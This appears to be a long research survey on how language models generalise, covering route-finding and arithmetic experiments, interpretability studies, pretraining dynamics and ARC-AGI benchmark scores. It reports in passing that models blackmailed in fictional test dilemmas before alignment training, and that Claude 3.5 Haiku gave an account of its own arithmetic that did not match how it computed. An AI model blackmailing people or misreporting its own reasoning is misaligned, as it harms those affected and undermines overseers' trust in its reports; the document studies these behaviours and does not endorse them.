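Training a model from scratch removes the doubt about pretraining. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, did this with small language models that learned to find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some roads blocked. They first pretrained a model on long random walks over all the maps, including the test maps, so that it learned which points were next to each other. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes from a single map of 2,000 points. Given a start and an end, it had to write the route as a series of compass directions, without reasoning first.

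On maps that shared no points with the training map, the model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time. It could not have copied these routes, because it had never seen a shortest route between any of those points. This is strong evidence of principle transfer, stronger than a test of a finished model could provide. But the model already knew the layout of the test maps from pretraining, so it carried over a way of finding routes on a map it knew.

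The same model did much worse on routes longer than those it had trained on. It got 77.4% of routes of 21–30 steps right and 53.0% of those of 31–40 steps. A long route might fail simply because it contains more places to go wrong. To test this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, each short enough to fall within the training range, and asked the model for the parts separately. The success rate on whole routes then breaks down as

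$$P(\text{whole}) = P(\text{whole} \mid \text{both parts})\,P(\text{both parts}) + P(\text{whole, but not both parts})$$

For the longest routes, the numbers are

$$0.530 \approx 0.589 \times 0.796 + 0.061$$

The model could solve both parts of a route separately 79.6% of the time, so working through one part and then the other would have got the whole route right about as often. But when it could solve both parts, it found the whole route in only 58.9% of cases. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to keep applying the method over a longer answer, rather than from difficult stretches of road.

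Adding a few longer routes to the training data largely fixed the problem. Success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the data. Shorter routes helped much less, even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made performance worse. The model had a rule that worked on any map it had learned, but only up to a certain length. Anyone who calls this principle transfer therefore has to specify which kind of change the principle still works under.

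The choice of training examples also affected how well the model performed on new maps. With the same small number of examples, it reached 94% when each example was a different route-finding question, and 82% when there were fewer questions with up to 32 solutions each. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. In one category of problems, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% with questions chosen to cover as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 72% with fewer questions and ten solutions for each.

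RL never did better than the best fine-tuned model on new maps or longer routes here, although it was less likely to get worse when training went on too long. Letting the model try ten times and keeping its shortest answer raised the scores, but they still fell as routes got longer. The RL result seems to conflict with RL's advantage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Tong and colleagues point out that RL is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, and a computer can produce a shortest route almost as easily as it can check one. Their fine-tuning examples were also perfect solutions in the only format the model used. In Zhang and colleagues' study, much of the harm from fine-tuning came from solutions that the model had not written itself, so RL may have had less to improve on in the route experiment.

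### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared learning from the prompt with learning through fine-tuning, using facts that could not have been in the models' earlier training data. Most of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. A simple test of generalisation is to state a fact in one direction and ask about it in the other. For example, if "femp are more dangerous than glon", then glon are less dangerous than femp.

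The largest difference appeared with invented celebrities. The model was fine-tuned on sentences that gave a name and then a description, such as Daphne Barrington and the title of a film she had directed. Each test question gave a description and four names to choose from. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was about the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning, it was close to zero, because the model always chose names that had come after a description in its training sentences, whoever the question was about. With the same sentences in its prompt, the model got almost every question right.

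Syllogisms gave a similar but less extreme result. The model saw pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to choose the valid conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six possibilities. Fine-tuning raised accuracy above chance, but the prompt worked much better. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model relied partly on which words tended to occur together. That approach gives the right answer for simple syllogisms like this one but fails for many others, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

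Facts were easier to reverse when they belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers took a real hierarchy of animals and objects and replaced its words with nonsense, so that "gruds are abmes" stood for "dogs are mammals". Fine-tuning now had some success on reversed facts, possibly because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Neither method did well when the training data contained only one fact about a category.

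The model could reverse a statement in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it failed to reverse facts stored in its weights. To address this, Lampinen and colleagues put the training text in the model's prompt, had the model write out reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The resulting model often did better than one given the original text in its prompt. A failure after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model can't retrieve the relevant fact, rather than that it lacks the rule.

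Learning from the prompt has a serious weakness of its own, which appears in the programming experiments. Zhang and colleagues did no training and instead put one solved seed problem in the prompt. The table gives the model's scores when this example was the seed matched to the test problem.

| In the prompt | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
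| The matched seed problem, solved | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The matched example helped far more than either fine-tuning or RL on problems with a new story, but it made the model worse at problems that needed a different solution, even those from the same family. A randomly chosen example lowered scores at every distance. Adding pseudocode and a note that the solution logic was identical raised the new-story score to about 80%, but similar additions did not help on same-family problems.

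Part of the difficulty is finding the right example. A language model that read all 64 seed problems picked the correct match for every retold problem, while a standard search by text similarity found it 47.5% of the time. Once the right example is in the prompt, the model can reuse the program it contains. High scores on retold problems are therefore evidence that the model recognised the same problem in a different form, and weaker evidence that it could apply the underlying principle to a problem that needs a new program.

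### Training on cases, advice and reasons

Developers face the same choice when they train a model to behave well. They can show it examples of good conduct in situations like those in a test, or teach it something more general and hope this carries over. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Teaching Claude Why*, using the blackmail scenario and other fictional dilemmas.

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test eventually cut misconduct from 22% to about 1%. Training on advice to users worked as well on the test with far less text, and did better on a broader assessment. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

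This comparison of cases with advice resembles Zhang and colleagues' comparison at equal recall. In both, two models do about equally well on the cases nearest to the training data but differ on more distant ones. The comparison of cases with advice is less controlled, however, because the kinds of training text differed in quality as well as in distance from the test, and nobody has a scale for measuring how far an audit is from a story.

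Despite its advantage, training on advice and reasons is not guaranteed to carry over to every situation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

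## Can we see inside a model which level it is using?

In the experiments described so far, researchers infer a model's method from its answers. They can also examine the computation inside the network, trace an answer to the training documents that influenced it, or teach the model something new and see what it assumes. These approaches mainly help show whether a model reuses patterns or applies a principle.

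### A network that memorised first and generalised later

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks can memorise their training examples, fail on other examples for a long time, then quite suddenly get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network.

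Their task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 wraps around to 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

By then the network was adding by rotation:

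1. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It stores the sine and cosine of this angle.
2. It combines the angles of the two numbers. If these are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, school trigonometry gives $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and a similar rule gives the sine.
3. For each possible answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
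4. It adds up the results for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The last step is needed because a single value of $k$ may barely separate the right answer from a wrong one. With $k = 1$, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. If the five values the network used count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

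Finding sines and cosines in a network doesn't prove that the network uses them. A common technique called probing trains a simple classifier to read some property from a network's internal activity. Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that a successful probe shows the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also alter the network's activity and measure the effect. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any of the five frequencies from the network's output, its errors increased sharply. Deleting everything except those frequencies slightly improved its performance.

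They used the same deletions to follow the network through training. It memorised for the first 1,400 passes. The rotation method then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while test accuracy barely moved. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. The cause seems to be weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than a table of answers does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

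A tester who saw only the scores at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network was only memorising, even though it had already learned most of a general method. But this method is general only within this task. Its frequencies are tied to 113, so it would not work on a clock with 112 hours.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found grokking and the same trigonometric method in a model that generates images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular task) for the same sums. So even small networks with the same task may use different methods.

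Researchers can also miss a rule that a network is using. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime number looked much messier than those that learned to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they looked messy because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. The networks were turning multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 6 is $3^3$ and 4 is $3^4$, so adding the exponents gives their product, $3^7$, which is 3.

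### Arithmetic in larger models

The findings are less clear-cut in ordinary language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies four open models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, and reports most of its results for Llama3-8B. The researchers used a method called activation patching. They give the model one arithmetic problem, such as 21 + 17, and record the activity of each part. They then give it another, such as 226 − 68, and replace one part's activity with its recording from the first problem. If the answer changes a lot, that part matters for arithmetic.

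The circuit they found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on sums it could do. In its later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as the first number being even. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more likely as an answer. It takes many of these patterns together to make an answer such as 158 the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their program matched 91% of the important neurons to some such pattern.

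Interventions support this account. Switching off the neurons for one kind of pattern lowered accuracy on the sums that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the heuristics built up gradually from early on. The researchers found no sign of a different method that came before or replaced them, so nothing like grokking seems to have happened.

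Nikankin and colleagues' conclusion may depend on how these models tokenise numbers. Llama3-8B receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't easily work digit by digit as children do. The researchers accept that models that split numbers into separate digits might use another method. They also chose which kinds of pattern to look for, and these would not have included a rule that humans don't recognise.

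In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method they describe in *Circuit Tracing*. To add 36 and 59, the model uses several paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. Another looks up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, so its explanation did not describe how it had computed the sum.

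The look-up for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, it helped the model add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and so predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the look-up for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore used one memorised table entry for many tasks that looked quite different.

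*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the evidence as divided between heuristics and more structured methods, with no unified account yet. But the two sides overlap, because in both cases a model combines rough estimates with exact facts about digits. A fact about last digits holds for numbers of any length, while a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is useful only in that range. A model that uses both would partly apply a rule and partly reuse patterns.

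None of this shows how the leading models of 2026 do arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a one-layer network, and they warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits. *Circuit Tracing* makes the job easier by tracing a "replacement model", a more readable approximation that can leave out or distort what the original does. Current models can also write out a long calculation or run a program, and a circuit that explains how a model produces one token explains only one step of that process.

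### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A model that recalls an answer should depend on training documents that contain it, while one that applies a method should depend on those that teach or use the method, even if the numbers differ. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

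The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with an influence function:

$$\text{influence}(x) = -\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the model's error in predicting document $x$, and $f$ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its answer. The $\nabla_\theta$ terms describe how $L$ and $f$ change with the weights $\theta$. $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the weights would move if the document counted slightly more in training. The score is positive if that movement would make the answer more likely.

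Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a simple equation. The models worked through the reasoning questions step by step.

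The factual and reasoning questions depended on different documents. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found an answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. They did find steps of the solution to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents that had little influence, so a lack of answers in the documents doesn't fully explain the result.

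A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the researchers found code or formulas for calculating a slope among the 100 most influential documents. The factual questions mostly didn't share influential documents, and the same was true of control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning.

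This is good evidence against recall of whole answers. It is weaker evidence against pattern reuse, because many of the influential documents contain similar arithmetic with other numbers. A model using a bag of heuristics would also draw on thousands of such examples, and the same examples would help it with many different sums. The documents that state the formula for a slope are stronger evidence, but even they don't show what the model learned from them.

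The sample was also a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, though they consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. They also left out all fine-tuning data. Ranking all the pretraining documents for one question takes about as much computing as pretraining, so nobody could routinely check a leading model this way, even with access to its data.

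Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that when models were pretrained on sequences generated by simple algorithms, particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills. This supports the view that models can learn something reusable from examples of a procedure.

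### What a model assumes about planets

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star, totalling 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

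Vafa and colleagues used a test called an inductive bias probe to find out which rule produced this high score. They fine-tuned the model on a small new dataset that a proposed theory could explain, then looked at how it predicted the rest of the data, which it had to do from its own assumptions because it had seen so few examples. They repeated this with 100 small datasets, each based on quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics, such as relative positions and velocities. The model often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

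They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple method that was given the true physical state, so the task was feasible.

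Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Models trained on game records almost always chose legal moves. When researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had kept as much of the position as it needed to predict moves.

A smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. The prompt contained a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without labelling those values as forces. These models can state Newton's law on request, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied here.

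In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the orbit model's failure on its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The model therefore had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it never did so accurately. As a result, it could not work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

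Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary coordinates, adding noise to stop errors from building up. They varied how many past positions a model could use and tested how well probes could read physical quantities from its internal activity. The table gives the share of variation that the best probe explained.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
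| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The model given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done, while the one given only two positions seems to calculate the force. The model with the longer history made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not favour Newton's method.

The original failure therefore doesn't show that transformers can't learn physical laws. But Liu and colleagues used probes, which have the weakness Kendiukhov describes, and their tests don't show that the second model would apply Newton's law to a new task. Fitting ellipses is also a kind of principle, since it works for any planet on an elliptical orbit, but it doesn't carry over to questions about force.

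The inductive bias probe can test only for a theory that the researchers already have in mind. A poor result may also come from the fine-tuning, because Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found that a model can fail to use information it was fine-tuned on, even if it handles the same information well in a prompt.

### Switching during pretraining

Nanda and colleagues' network switched once from memorised answers to a general method and did not switch back. Wen, Wu and colleagues, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026), found that large models can switch back and forth. They examined copies saved during the pretraining of four open models: OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. Most of the six tests in their main suite set a tempting shallow answer against the correct one.

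| Test | Example | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Equations whose answer is always 83, then −25 = −41 + *a* | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| What sounds true | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then the claim that the North Star is the brightest star at night | True | False |
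| Intuition | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Hidden identity | 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about the person's name or doctor | None in particular | The right name |

On the test with successive answers, OLMo3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings appeared across models and tests and continued late in training. They also appeared in two tests that used fine-tuning. In one, a model received inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function and had to describe what the function did.

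Wen and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks rose smoothly, so the saved copies were not unstable at everything. A single further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging five successive copies reduced the swings without removing them. They also plotted the probabilities of the two answers, since accuracy alone can make a small change look large.

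Larger models gave the general answer more often, but their results still fluctuated on harder tests. A copy that did well on one dataset often did badly on another. The correlation between scores was only 0.43 even for two sets of film reviews with flipped labels, and it was below 0.1 between reviews and news topics. This fits the view that a level belongs to a model on a particular set of tasks, but the level can also depend on when training stopped.

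Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited room in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which kind prevails. In a small experiment with the successive-answers test, they could make the model settle into either general or shallow behaviour by choosing what it trained on next. However, they inferred the circuits from the model's behaviour and did not find them in the weights. Both kinds of circuit might be present throughout, as they were for a time in Nanda and colleagues' network, with only the balance between them changing. Activation patching on the copies of the model saved at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens could help show whether this is the case.

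The swings may also affect finished models. Wen and colleagues took a copy of OLMo3 32B from 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well across their tests, and one from 4.9 trillion, which did badly, and fine-tuned both on mathematics. The earlier copy improved much more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and also did better on it than the copy from the end of pretraining. They compared only a few copies of one model, but developers who keep the last copy by default may be losing some generalisation.

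## Can a system work out unknown rules in an unfamiliar environment?

Vafa and colleagues could look for Newton's law in their orbit model because they already knew the law. In the ARC-AGI tests, the system itself has to find a rule that someone invented for the test. Chollet published the first version in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the system a few examples of a rule being applied. ARC-AGI-3 puts the system into a game without stating the rules or the goal, so the system has to experiment.

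### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells wide and high. In a typical puzzle, the left-hand grid of each pair has green outlines on black, and the right-hand grid is the same except that the cells inside the outlines are yellow. The system then gets a new left-hand grid and has to produce the matching right-hand grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes concepts such as objects and inside versus outside. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules. For example, the fill colour might depend on how many holes another shape has. People take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and five minutes for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

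Each puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from hidden puzzles, so a system can't just remember the answers. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best result, 53.5%, came from test-time training, which trains a model further on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. ARC-AGI-2 was much harder, and the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 reached 24%.

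*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loop as the defining theme of the 2025 competition. In a refinement loop, the system proposes a solution to one puzzle, checks it against the examples, revises it and tries again. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Some loops also change the model. SOAR, for example, fine-tunes a language model on its own search attempts, and ARC Prize reports that it reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

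Systems can solve some ARC puzzles with very little stored knowledge. CompressARC, which trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle, solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a system that uses no neural network and instead searches for short programs that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles.

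Large language models, by contrast, may have seen many similar puzzles. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. This strongly suggests that its training data included plenty of ARC material, but not that it included the hidden puzzles.

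A developer could raise a model's score without seeing the hidden puzzles. It could have a model invent millions of puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. A hidden puzzle would then probably resemble one the model had practised, and the model could solve it largely by reusing patterns. The Foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model can infer a new rule.

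### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. At each turn the system receives a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, each standing for one of 16 colours, and a list of allowed actions. The actions can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system gets no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal.

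In a game called ls20, the player moves through a maze carrying a symbol. Some markers rotate the symbol and others change its colour. The player has to make the symbol match a target and bring it there before running out of energy. Each refuelling station works only once. New players know none of this and have to find out what they control, what each marker does and what counts as winning.

Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. A player who wins the first level by luck has nothing to carry over to the next. The levels therefore test principle transfer within a game, using a principle the player first had to discover.

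The 25 public games only demonstrate the format. Another 55 are semi-private because the Foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps a further 55 fully private for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

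To set a human standard, the Foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game without instructions. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this threshold, not that a typical person can solve them all. For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranked player among those who completed it, such as the third best of five.

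The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the system takes $a_l$, its score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and zero if it doesn't finish. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it earns $(10/20)^2 = 0.25$, a quarter of the credit. With 100 actions it would earn 1%. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. As printed, the formula allows a level score of $1.15^2$, or about 132%, although the text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the maximum as 115%.

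Later levels count for more. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

and the final result is the average over all games. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but needs twice as many actions on the last. It scores $(1+2+3+4+5\times 0.25)/15$, or 75%. If it stops after three levels, it can't score more than 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it played them.

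Only actions in the game count towards the score. A system can think, write programs and simulate moves for as long as it likes without a penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience of a new game a system needs, which is one part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It does not account for how much computing or prior knowledge the system uses.

### The scores of 2026

No leading model scored above 0.5% on the semi-private games at launch. The Foundation later studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1% (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). According to Rodionov (2026) in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, the study found that the models noticed what an action did in one place but didn't work out a correct general rule, treated a new game as if it were a familiar one, or completed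 an early level without learning anything that helped with the next. The second error is a clear case of reusing a pattern where it doesn't apply.

Scores then rose very quickly, as a selection from the results published by ARC Prize shows.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
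| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and badly on the games. Evidently, a system that can infer a rule from well-chosen examples can't necessarily work out what to try without them. Training on similar puzzles may also have raised the puzzle scores.

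The jump from 7.78% to 99.95% in two months overstates how much the models themselves improved, because the harness changed as well.

### One model, two scores

In July OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. They traced this to two features of the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long histories instead of cutting them. The score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores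 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

The Foundation now publishes results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves.

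The Standard harness may underrate the model because it doesn't retain the model's reasoning between moves. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle with a long game. In that harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how long it thought before each move, rising from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With retained reasoning, it scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium upwards. Astra could clearly work out the rules, but in the Standard harness it probably had to work out much of the game repeatedly.

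The other reading is that the higher score comes from the model and its software together, and that only a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies. The ranking does depend on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness, although GPT-6.2 is ahead in the published results above. Gemini 4 Argon's score falls from 97.5% to 49.8%. The Foundation also had a good reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness around three public games. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the score remained at 0%.

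The Duke harness shows that software designed for a few games may not help with others. But the Provider Adapter is a general way to keep a model's own reasoning, and contains no game strategies. The 99.9% figure is therefore more informative about whether a system can discover unknown rules. The lower figure is more useful for comparing models under the same restrictions, and judging how much an ability depends on memory requires both. Whether the notes and reasoning that a harness keeps count as self-modification is a separate question.

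### Perception, programs or planning?

Other researchers have varied the harness to find out what makes a system good at these games. Most used the public games, which may have been in the training data of any model released after March. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bottom four rows are for maximum reasoning effort.

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
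| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings, with reasoning retained | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with notes and tools | 62.3% |
| Codex, keeping a written account of the rules (Rodionov) | 96.0% |
| Schema, which keeps the rules as a program (Zeng and colleagues) | 96.7% |
| Codex, keeping a program and checking it (Rodionov) | 98.8% |

Familiarity with the games can't easily explain differences this large, since the model was the same throughout. But the harnesses differ in many ways at once, so researchers have to change one part at a time to find out which parts matter.

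Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that the main obstacle is perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the first level of the game ls20 after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and six when it also had a description of the layout and could write code. People need about ten. But Banwait tried each version only once. In another test, the model solved a harder level after being told what the objects were and how the game worked, so that test didn't isolate perception.

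Adding a module that describes shapes and spatial relations to Banwait's system raised its score on the public games only from 59.4% to 63.5%, with one run each. The Duke result is also evidence against perception as the general obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly in the existing format once it had a suitable harness. Poor perception probably doesn't explain most failures, though it may explain particular ones.

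Rodionov tested whether writing the rules down as a program helps an agent. All four versions of the agent used Codex and could run code. One had to keep a written account of the game, and a second also had to keep a working program that simulated it. The other two were also asked to simplify the program, and one of them had tools to check it against everything that had happened so far. Rodionov ran each version on the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

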